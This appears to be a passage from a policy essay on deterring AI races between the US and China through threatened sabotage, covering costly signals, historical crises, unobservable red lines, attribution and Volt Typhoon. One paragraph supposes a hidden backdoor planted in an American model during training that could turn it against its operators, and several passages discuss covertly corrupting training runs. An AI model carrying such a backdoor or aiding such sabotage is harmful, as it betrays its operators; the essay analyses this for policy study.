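| Reducible costs | Now, with some of it offset if it keeps its word | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily | Protecting its own power grid and datacentres against reprisals |

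Quek tested four types of costly signal (tied hands, sunk costs, instalment costs and reducible costs) on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, and that its signal cost 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. For the first three types, only the high-cost signal made the threat more credible than a free one did. Reducible costs made it more credible even when they were low. The participants were members of the public reading a few lines about imaginary countries, although Quek cites an earlier study in which members of an elite responded to costly signals much as ordinary people did.

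The result may explain why some small gestures have worked. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of staff at the American base at Guantanamo. Just before he wrote to propose a settlement, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received a Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. Both steps would have reduced the harm of a war to the United States without making an American victory more likely. By the same logic, Beijing might convince Washington more easily by protecting its own datacentres than by making speeches, although a country planning to race in secret would protect its datacentres too.

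In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely than sinking costs does. Real leaders do sometimes bluff, which Fearon acknowledges as a puzzle. One answer is that most real signals both tie hands and sink costs. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observes that mobilising an army costs money whatever happens and also improves the chances of winning. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. A large, expensive cyber force has both effects too, so it would not prove that a government was willing to use it.

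Tying hands may also be weaker than the theory implies. Quek cites a historian's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that fear of a domestic audience played a crucial role in any of them. But research suggests that authoritarian leaders face such audiences too, so a public vow from Beijing may still be credible. Governments can also use costly signals to promise restraint, though *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that this is hard for a country that expects AI to give it overwhelming power.

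### Three signals and how rivals read them

In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces were driving the North Korean army back towards the 38th parallel, the line that divided Korea. Washington had no diplomatic relations with the new Communist government in Beijing, so on 3 October Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, sent a warning through the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950) records Zhou saying that China would intervene if American soldiers crossed the parallel.

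China's message reached American officials quickly and in detail. The State Department sent it to the Army the same day, according to Thompson in *China Threatens Intervention in Korean War (3 OCT 1950)*. Two days later, Acting Secretary of State Webb repeated it to American embassies in a *Circular telegram* (1950), including the exception that China would not act if only South Koreans crossed the parallel, and asked for any information about Chinese intentions. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (2007) recounts that many American officials still called the threat a bluff or doubted that China would intervene openly. American troops crossed the parallel, and Korean War Online's *Korean Service* estimates that about 80,000 Chinese troops entered Korea between 14 October and 1 November.

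Zhou had named a clear red line and meant it, but his warning looked like cheap talk. It came through a diplomat whom many in Washington thought too friendly to Beijing, just before a United Nations vote on the advance. China would have wanted to send such a message even if it did not intend to fight. China had also taken the costly step of moving troops near the border, and more than two thirds of those who later crossed had been there since July, but Washington read the movement as part of the bluff. The crossing itself would have been hard to dismiss, but China hid it to preserve surprise.

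Khrushchev's missile boasts backfired because many Americans believed them. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, he claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and he used this supposed advantage to press the Western powers to leave Berlin. Even in 1961, the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. But some US officials had forecast that it would have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s, and Kennedy campaigned for president on closing the "missile gap". His administration then sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes. Fear of Soviet missiles was not the only reason for the build-up, but it made the spending much easier to justify. In October 1961, a senior Pentagon official, relying on satellite photographs, announced that the United States was well ahead. The boasts had left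 the Soviet Union further behind and no longer able to bluff, which is one reason historians give for Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba the next year.

A boast can fail even if it is believed, because the other side may have a better response than conceding. If Beijing exaggerated how close it was to superintelligence to win an equal voice, Americans who want to race would cite the claim to support their case. If it exaggerated its ability to sabotage, Washington might spend more on protecting datacentres.

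Saddam Hussein's signals reached an audience he had not intended. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed chemical and biological weapons that it had not declared to the United Nations, but it obstructed inspectors for years and never convincingly accounted for the weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Saddam had wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he still had them. He told his American interrogator much the same. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who worked from Iraqi records, gives more weight to confusion inside the regime and its fear of admitting past lies. Whatever the cause, American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq still had such weapons. Iraq then truthfully declared that it had none, but the Bush administration dismissed the declaration.

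Statements about AI commonly reach several audiences at once. When a laboratory tells investors that it will soon automate its own research, Chinese analysts hear the claim too and may take it for a statement of American policy. CSET warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about the costs of signals differently from governments.

### Showing a weapon without losing it

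A state can prove a capability by demonstrating it, but some weapons work only while they are secret. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) gives the example of reported American efforts to disable North Korean missiles by cyber and electronic means. If North Korean engineers learned which weaknesses these methods exploited, they could fix them. During the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines with great success and kept this secret. After a spy ring told Moscow, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the tracking ability they had lost.

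The owner of such a weapon has three unattractive choices. It can say nothing, in which case the weapon deters nobody. It can claim to have the weapon without proof, but the rival probably won't believe it. Or it can demonstrate the weapon and let the rival work out a defence. Fearon describes Japan in the same position before its war with Russia in 1904. Japanese commanders thought they had an even chance of winning, while Russian leaders were almost certain that Japan would lose and wouldn't dare attack. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than the Russians realised, but Russia had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and proving it would have meant giving away military secrets.

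*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) found that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they may be able to duplicate it and when they doubt that the rival can counter it. By that test, a saboteur should hide a flaw it has found in the software that runs a datacentre, since engineers could fix the flaw within days of learning about it. It can speak freely about the datacentre's dependence on a few power lines or a distant chip factory, which would take years to change. This is a problem for MAIM, because the attacks a government can safely advertise are often the physical ones it would be most afraid to carry out, and it can't reveal the covert cyberattacks it might actually launch.

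Deception can help a state demonstrate a capability without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union see that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false information about how they did so. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends displaying what a force can do while concealing the technical details. A saboteur might, for example, briefly shut down a minor system while hiding the method, though the shutdown would still give the target's engineers somewhere to start looking. Holmes also warns that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions.

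Secrecy can leave a government unsure of its own strength. Green and Long report that participants in classified American war games are often told nothing about how the most secret capabilities work. They must trust that these will perform, and one wargamer called them "magic pixie dust". An official who knows this little about a weapon will find it hard to make a convincing threat with it.

China could claim, without offering any proof, that it had planted hidden malicious code in an American model during training, and the threat might still work. The claim would be cheap talk, but very hard to disprove. If the Pentagon thought there was even a 5 percent chance that an AI system would act against it in battle, it might decline to use the system. The threshold in the bluffing example was 37.5 percent because stopping meant giving up the whole prize. A threat can succeed at much lower levels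 of belief when complying means giving up less, or when ignoring it risks more.

### Whether a threat of sabotage would be believed

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it. Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the potential saboteur.

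1. China will expect to lose its standing as a great power, or its government, if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. China will then take action that delays American development by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplied together, these give a chance of about 25 percent that MAIM will slow AI development substantially.

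Delaney expects China to watch American progress closely and to notice an acceleration that lasts months or years. But influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and even good spies can't report what an unprecedented technology will do. Chinese leaders may also trust their nuclear weapons to protect them.

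The second claim concerns China's resolve. Survival matters more to a government than almost anything else, and Beijing would find it hard to trust American promises about how the United States would use overwhelming power. On the other hand, China might fear American retaliation, or expect to keep up by copying or stealing American models. Attacking a civilian AI project, at least by physical means, is also far outside current norms.

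As for the third, Delaney thinks most Americans would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that China could make retreat easier by limiting its own development. But American hawks might see retreat as weakness. Washington might also assume that China was bluffing, because Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action, although its warning in October 1950 was sincere.

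Together, the first two estimates imply a 42 percent chance of effective Chinese sabotage. That would be just enough to stop a racing government with the stakes in the bluffing example, but if the prize were ten times the penalty, the chance would need to be 91 percent. The case for MAIM therefore depends as much on how highly Americans value superintelligence as on how likely they think effective Chinese sabotage is.

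In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threats of sabotage would be credible, mainly because the target can deter the saboteur. In 2018 the first Trump administration's review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if Americans believed this, they would ignore a Chinese threat of sabotage. Sabotage might also fail, because the target can rebuild datacentres or move training elsewhere, and a government that doubts its attack will work is less likely to launch it. They suggest that Washington could deter sabotage further by promising massive retaliation and strengthening its defences, though they call this strategy risky.

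Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments already have the motive and the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. Intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it even when little is at stake, so sabotaging an AI project would resemble what they already do. A government can also prove its willingness by acting in stages, with each limited attack showing that it is prepared to go further. Threats can work without being precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has taken down the American power grid, even though the exact threshold for retaliation is unknown.

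That last example also supports the critics. If fear of American retaliation keeps China from attacking the power grid, it may well keep China from attacking the largest datacentres. But the American threat concerns very destructive attacks, and quietly corrupting a training run would be far less destructive. Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore more convincing about the lower steps of the escalation ladder than about the higher ones. Acting in stages doesn't fully close that gap, because the early steps demand little of the government taking them. Most of the cheap signals in Quek's experiments were no more convincing than free ones, and an unresolved government could launch a minor cyberattack as easily as a resolved one.

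Minor attacks might still be enough. Sabotage that delayed the Americans by six months would remove most of their seven-month lead. Beijing could threaten a delay of that size without threatening war, but it would have to keep sabotaging American projects. Delaney also expects that the United States would probably escalate if China did this while racing ahead with its own projects.

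## Red lines that rivals cannot clearly observe

Zhou Enlai's warning of October 1950 failed because Washington didn't believe it, but the line he drew was clear. The 38th parallel was on every map, both sides could tell when an army had crossed it, and the crossing happened on a particular day. A threat to sabotage an AI project needs an equally clear red line. Both governments must define it in the same way and be able to see whether anyone has crossed it, and the crossing must happen at a recognisable moment.

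David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Four concern the threat itself and how the target weighs it. The other three require a red line that a rival must cross to take the unwanted action, and that the deterring state can monitor and communicate clearly. Abecassis considers the lack of such a line the main flaw in MAIM.

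### Four candidates

The size of a datacentre is the easiest thing to see. Epoch AI finds large sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images, then estimates their power and computing capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the biggest, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the average of about 800 that the city of San Diego uses. A foreign intelligence agency can make the same estimates from these public sources.

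Chinese sites are harder to measure, but outsiders can still estimate the capacity of some. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts for AI. National totals are much less certain. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's datacentre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Several of the largest owners have never been listed on a stock exchange, so they don't publish accounts for investors.

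A limit in megawatts would still make a poor red line. Horinger has about 30 percent as much power as Colossus 2, SpaceX's giant datacentre in Tennessee, but only about 7 percent of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. The same limit would allow an American project roughly four times as much computing as a Chinese one. A government could also spread a project across many smaller sites. The 60 or so giant sites that Epoch AI was tracking in July had only about 27 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

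It is also hard to tell from a datacentre's size what it is used for. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same datacentres to experiment on models, train them and run them for customers. Even at Horinger, Cottier and Bye had to infer from Huawei's documents that much of the campus is meant for AI, and the servers there suit both training models and running them.

Training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model, is easier to define. Two governments could agree on an exact limit, but only the developer would know when a training run passed it. A satellite can show that chips are drawing power, but not what they are calculating. The limit would also lose its meaning as methods improved. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than its American rivals, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump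 administrations said it surprised them. According to MIRI's analysis, developers can also greatly extend a model's abilities after the main training, so a model could stay under the limit and still become dangerous later.

Benchmark scores measure what a model can do, which is closer to what a rival fears. But the developer decides whether to run a test and whether to publish the result. If a high score could provoke sabotage, the developer has good reason to do neither. The tests are also crude. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and they judge that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Abecassis points out that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, so a laboratory could accidentally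 cross a red line based on that skill.

Hendrycks and Khoja favour drawing the line at fully automated AI research. Of the four lines, this is the closest to the actual danger but the hardest to observe. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and nobody outside the company can check it. Even if Beijing trusted the figure, it would still have to decide what percentage was intolerable.

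Delaney and Abecassis both warn that this invites "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps so small that none seems to justify a response. A government that wouldn't risk a crisis when the automated share rose from 60 to 65 percent would have much the same reasons to wait when it reached 70.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres. Both are easier to monitor, and a rival would have years to respond instead of weeks. Abecassis accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. The limit would also be hard to agree on. An equal cap near China's present level would require the United States to give up most of its computing power, while a freeze at existing levels would make the American lead permanent.

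### Why closer watching may not help

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the fullest case that MAIM requires too much of intelligence agencies. Agencies can count chips, computing power and datacentres, but Arnold argues that better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much. His main example is DeepSeek's success.

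Progress may also come in bursts, so a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before a rival's analysts understood what had happened. Analysts also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, several of them spread over more than one site. Monitoring is probably easier for China, because security at American laboratories is lax, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state that watches its own people closely. American analysts can learn from the many models that Chinese companies release openly, but these releases reveal nothing about the models the companies keep private.

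Spying on a rival's AI project looks the same whether the aim is to monitor the project or to steal from it. An agent who copies a model to find out how capable it is has also stolen the model. Each government therefore has good reason to tighten security, which also hides what the other needs to see. Either government may also spread false information to make its project look less advanced than it is.

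Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular. The threat is supposed to apply when a rival crosses the red line, but without inspections nobody can tell whether it has. A government could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as ordinary datacentres or sites unrelated to AI, until the rival let inspectors in. States have good reason to resist such blackmail, and Abecassis thinks any information obtained this way would need very careful checking.

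### How often an alarm would be right

Poor observation can cause two kinds of mistake. In Arnold's examples, Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, conclude that it is pursuing superintelligence, and sabotage the project, or it might miss a powerful new model design. Even a fairly good intelligence service would make the first mistake often, because forbidden projects are rare.

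Suppose an agency watches 1,000 suspicious projects, 50 of which are forbidden. It flags 80 percent of the forbidden projects and 10 percent of the innocent ones. That makes 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, so only about 30 percent of its flags are correct.

A government might still attack a project that has a 30 percent chance of being forbidden. Attacking makes sense at those odds if missing a forbidden project is more than about 2.4 times as bad as wrecking a permitted one. Leaders who think, as Arnold does, that a miss could threaten their country's existence will easily judge it to be that much worse.

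A second source helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the agency also has informants who are as accurate as its satellites. Then 32 of the forbidden projects but only nine or ten of the innocent ones get flagged by both sources, so a project that both flag is forbidden 77 percent of the time.

But a government that waits for both sources misses more forbidden projects. The last column of the table uses the inequality from the first section to show the largest prize each policy could deter a rival from seeking. The calculation assumes that every attack succeeds and that the rival knows the odds.

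| The government attacks if | Forbidden projects hit (of 50) | Innocent projects hit (of 950) | Attacks that hit a forbidden project | Largest prize it can deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its only source flags the project | 40 | 95 | 30% | 3.5 times the penalty |
| Both sources flag it | 32 | about 10 | 77% | 1.75 times the penalty |
| Either source flags it | 48 | about 180 | 21% | 19 times the penalty |

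Attacking only when both sources raise an alarm spares nearly all innocent projects, but it halves the largest prize that the threat can deter a rival from pursuing. Attacking when either source raises an alarm deters far more strongly, but almost four in five attacks hit a project that broke no rule. If the prize is ten times the penalty, only attacking on either alarm deters the rival.

Real sources are rarely independent. Two agencies may study the same satellite images, and a project that is secretive for commercial reasons will look suspicious to everyone. If the second source flags half of the innocent projects flagged by the first, instead of a tenth, only 40 percent of the projects that both flag will be real violations.

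Flags also become less reliable if deterrence succeeds. If the threat of sabotage cut the share of forbidden projects from 5 percent to 1 percent, a single flag would be correct only about 7 percent of the time, even though the agency was as skilled as before.

### The reply from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that governments would spy on each other and consider sabotage even if no one had proposed a deterrence scheme, and that MAIM at least tries to add communication and inspection. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the threat would work. A rival has little reason to hold back if innocent projects are attacked nearly as often as forbidden ones.

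They also disagree about how fast automated research would advance. Abecassis says it might accelerate too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months to years. If so, a rival could collect more evidence before acting, which would make its alarms more accurate. But the extra time helps only if someone recognises that the process has begun. If even that red line proves too late, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that inspections could support earlier red lines with a wider margin of safety, which brings their position fairly close to that of Abecassis.

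Hendrycks and Khoja argue that red lines in general can deter without being precise, extending their point about the American power grid. Laws often rely on vague words such as "reasonable" and still govern behaviour. Governments could start with a deliberately vague line and make it clearer through continuing talks. If talks failed, the rival would learn from an early, limited act of sabotage that it had gone too far. Delaney notes that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that intrusions would go unpunished.

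In these cases, though, people are mostly unsure about the response, not the facts. NATO can see the jet on radar, and the pilot knows where it is. With an AI project, the rival may be unsure what has happened as well as what to do about it. Vague laws also work partly because courts settle disputed cases and publish their reasons, and no court does this for Washington and Beijing. Sabotage can send a message only if the target realises that its project was attacked and by whom.

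Ambiguity can therefore make a government more cautious about acts it knows its rival can see, but it does much less to restrain work inside a laboratory.

### What outsiders can't see

The strongest models in either country may be ones that their developers haven't released. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that unreleased models their researchers had tested in recent months had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies made the discoveries separately. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries.

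Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The later findings do concern cryptography in use, so there was good reason to keep the details from attackers.

Beijing can only guess what Washington now knows. A government that could break its rival's encryption could read the rival's secrets. The companies say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, but Chinese officials can't check this. They also can't tell how long American agencies knew before the announcement, or whether the agencies used what they knew. Watching datacentres wouldn't have helped, because the discoveries came from tests that the companies run on their models before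 release.

American officials' statements were hard to interpret. On 2 December the National Security Agency said that the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, it said in a joint statement with two other government bodies that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger. *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* (Segal, 2026) observes that many people misread the warnings as meaning that existing encryption was already at risk.

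In *Today's Viewpoint*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, the reporter Hu Dingkun (2026) noted that the American statements referred to "companies" and "discoveries" in the plural. Hu concluded that more than one company had found something, that there were discoveries beyond those Anthropic had published, and that the unpublished ones were probably more dangerous. The companies' joint statement confirms the first two points, but the wording can't establish how dangerous the discoveries are, which is what a rival would most want to know.

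Washington also has to guess what Chinese AI models can do. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), researchers at Finnish and Chinese universities credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of which they rated critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. The researchers published their report, but a Chinese laboratory that found something more useful to its government might keep it secret.

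## Covert sabotage and the conflict between secrecy and warning

On the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder, a government that has correctly identified a forbidden AI project would act against it in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at disabling projects by cyberattack, for instance by corrupting training data or undermining a datacentre's cooling, so that they can avoid using missiles. Training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, which gives an attacker cover. Some attacks would leave few signs of intrusion and cause "minimal diplomatic fallout".

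The same proposal requires each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, which conflicts with keeping attacks covert. An attack that the target mistakes for a fault causes no diplomatic trouble but gives no warning, while one that the target recognises gives a warning but also a reason to retaliate.

Deniability does make the threat of sabotage more credible, because a government that can strike without revealing itself has less to fear from reprisals. This partly answers Wildeford and Delaney, who doubted that China would risk American retaliation. But if nobody can trace the attack, the saboteur has to warn the target some other way.

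### Four ways to read a failure

When a training run fails or a datacentre overheats, the owner has to decide whether somebody caused it. If a rival did, and the owner correctly identifies both the attack and the attacker, the owner learns that the rival can reach the project and is willing to act. MAIM depends on sabotage conveying this message. The owner also gains evidence to justify a reprisal, and its engineers learn which weakness to repair.

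The owner may instead take the attack for an accident. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) gives the example of Stuxnet, which made Iran's centrifuges malfunction for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. European security researchers eventually found the worm, which had infected computers worldwide. Until then the attack could slow Iran's programme but not deter it, because Iran didn't know it had been attacked. An AI laboratory in the same position would probably blame its own code and start again.

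The opposite mistake is to see an attack where there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to break into its voter database. The intruders were testers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to imitate a Russian attack. MAIM could make such false alarms more common, because a government that expects sabotage has more reason to suspect it when a cooling system breaks down.

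Finally, the owner may recognise an attack and blame the wrong party. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, hackers working through Abu Dhabi stole data from American military computers. Investigators at first attributed the attacks to Iraq, and Washington sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Hendrycks and colleagues say the owner of an AI project should expect sabotage if any rival finds the risk unacceptable, so an attack on an American laboratory need not come from China.

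Some invented numbers show how hard it is to send a message by sabotage. Suppose a large project has ten serious failures a year from ordinary causes, and a rival secretly causes one more. If all eleven look alike, the chance that any one of them is sabotage is about 9 percent. Now suppose the saboteur leaves a trace that appears after 90 percent of its attacks but only 2 percent of ordinary failures. The chance that a failure with the trace is sabotage is

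0.9 / (0.9 + 10 × 0.02),

or about 82 percent. The trace turns a puzzling fault into a warning, but it also gives the target much of the proof it would need to justify a reprisal.

### Why better detection can weaken deterrence

Baliga and colleagues show that a target can make this problem worse by investing in better detection. In their model, one of several potential attackers may get a chance to strike a defender. The defender then sees either nothing or a sign of an attack, which may be misleading. It gains by retaliating against the guilty party and loses by retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough of who attacked. A potential attacker strikes if its gain outweighs the extra risk of retaliation.

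Potential attackers therefore affect one another even if they have no contact. When one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack more safely. Some attackers exploit this by imitating another country. According to American authorities, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to disrupt the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea already had a reputation for such attacks. In the model, attackers most often imitate countries that are aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. China's reputation makes it attractive to imitate, and also lets Beijing plausibly blame an imitator when it is guilty.

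In one of the paper's examples, Israel and Saudi Arabia are equally likely to get an opportunity to attack Iran. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. Iran then improves its detection so that it no longer misses any Israeli attacks, but some of the newly detected attacks appear to come from Saudi Arabia.

| What Iran sees | After a Saudi attack | After an Israeli attack, old detection | After an Israeli attack, new detection |
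|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Signs pointing to Israel | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Signs pointing to Saudi Arabia | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

With the old detection, Israel takes 80 percent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 percent. The risk of retaliation deters them from taking the others, where they have less to gain. Signs pointing to Israel are right 76 percent of the time, which is just enough for Iran to act on them. Signs pointing to Saudi Arabia are always right.

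With the new detection, if attack rates stayed the same, signs pointing to Saudi Arabia would be right only 38 percent of the time, so Iran stops acting on them. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation, so it attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so signs pointing to Israel are now right only 62 percent of the time, and Iran stops acting on those too. Israel then also attacks whenever it can, and Iran ends up detecting more attacks than before but deterring none.

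Detecting more attacks strengthens deterrence if the defender can attribute the additional attacks as well as those it already detected. Reducing false alarms always helps. But seeking too much certainty can backfire even when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. When an attack comes from a North Korean server without that code, American officials have a new reason to doubt that North Korea was responsible, so they retaliate less often. In the paper's example, North Korea responds by attacking at 33 percent of its opportunities instead of 25 percent.

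The same thing could happen to a government that is trying to deter AI research. If Beijing recruited a well-placed informant in an American laboratory, it might take the informant's silence as a reason to ignore suspicious satellite images. A laboratory that knew this could take more risks. In the model, however, attackers know how good the defender's information is, and a laboratory would rarely know about the informant.

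*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by the same three researchers, recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't. This is sensible advice for the target of sabotage, but a saboteur that expects the target to follow it has even more reason to hide its identity.

In their model, building up an arsenal of quiet cyberattacks could also weaken deterrence, because a defender that is unsure who is guilty may use a milder weapon instead of a harsher one. A racing state might then expect a corrupted training run rather than a missile strike. This would weaken deterrence only if a missile strike had been a serious possibility, and few governments would bomb a datacentre on doubtful evidence.

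### Volt Typhoon and the Geneva meeting

China and the United States may already have used secret access to each other's systems as a warning, though over Taiwan rather than AI. Washington attributes Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American infrastructure, to the Chinese state. *People's Republic of China Cyber Threat*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says that the hackers entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some in Guam. The targets didn't fit ordinary espionage, and CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI concluded with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

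The hackers had stayed in some networks for at least five years, according to OODA Loop's *US Says China's Volt Typhoon Hackers 'Pre-Positioning' for Cyberattacks Against Critical Infrastructure* (2024). They hid by using tools already installed on the computers they entered. Hiding was a poor way to send a warning, if they meant to send one during those years. Discovery made the threat visible but also put the access at risk. TSA's *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024) describes guidance that the American agencies issued to help organisations find such intruders.

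The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had acknowledged the Volt Typhoon hacking campaign at a meeting with American officials in Geneva the previous December (quoted in Paganini, 2025, *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*). Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry, reportedly indicated that the hacks resulted from American military support for Taiwan, but neither Wang nor any colleague directly said that China was responsible.

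Former and current US officials told the newspaper that they took the remarks as confirmation, and as an attempt to scare the United States away from a future conflict over Taiwan. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces a passage in which a former official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" but said that most of the delegation heard a tacit admission and a warning. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* reports that the remarks startled the Americans because Chinese officials usually blamed criminals or accused the United States.

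Beijing had taken that position only two months earlier, in October 2024, when China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cited Chinese reports that Volt Typhoon was really an international ransomware group, in *Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (2024). After the newspaper story appeared, the ministry called it "complete disinformation" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025). The spokesperson accused the United States of attacking China's critical infrastructure and urged it to act responsibly "so as to avoid miscalculation". In August 2025, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025), the ministry endorsed a Chinese report that Washington had attacked China through other countries, including Germany and Singapore.

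The story relies on unnamed American officials. Beijing's denial doesn't settle whether it is true, since the ministry would probably have denied the remark even if Wang had made it. If the officials' account is accurate, the private hint connected the intrusions to a particular American policy, which the intrusions alone had not done.

Even so, the signal fell well short of common knowledge. The Americans thought they had understood it, but the Chinese delegation couldn't be sure of that, and at least some Americans seem to have heard something else. The American officials present also belonged to an outgoing administration, so their successors had to rely on a second-hand account of an ambiguous remark.

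Washington treated some Chinese hacking as a threat of sabotage and some as ordinary espionage. According to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, it saw Volt Typhoon as an unacceptable provocation but regarded Salt Typhoon, a separate campaign that spied on the calls and messages of senior officials, as similar to its own espionage. It could tell the two apart partly because Volt Typhoon's targets included water utilities, which have few secrets worth stealing. An intruder preparing to sabotage a project at an AI laboratory could be mistaken for an ordinary spy, because the laboratory has many such secrets.

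### When both sides keep the secret

The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that secrecy can also prevent a war, using the Korean War as a main example. From late 1950 until the spring of 1953, Soviet crews secretly took part in every major air battle. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a set of reviews of the book, puts the number of Soviet personnel in air combat and anti-aircraft roles at 40,000 to 70,000. According to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft.

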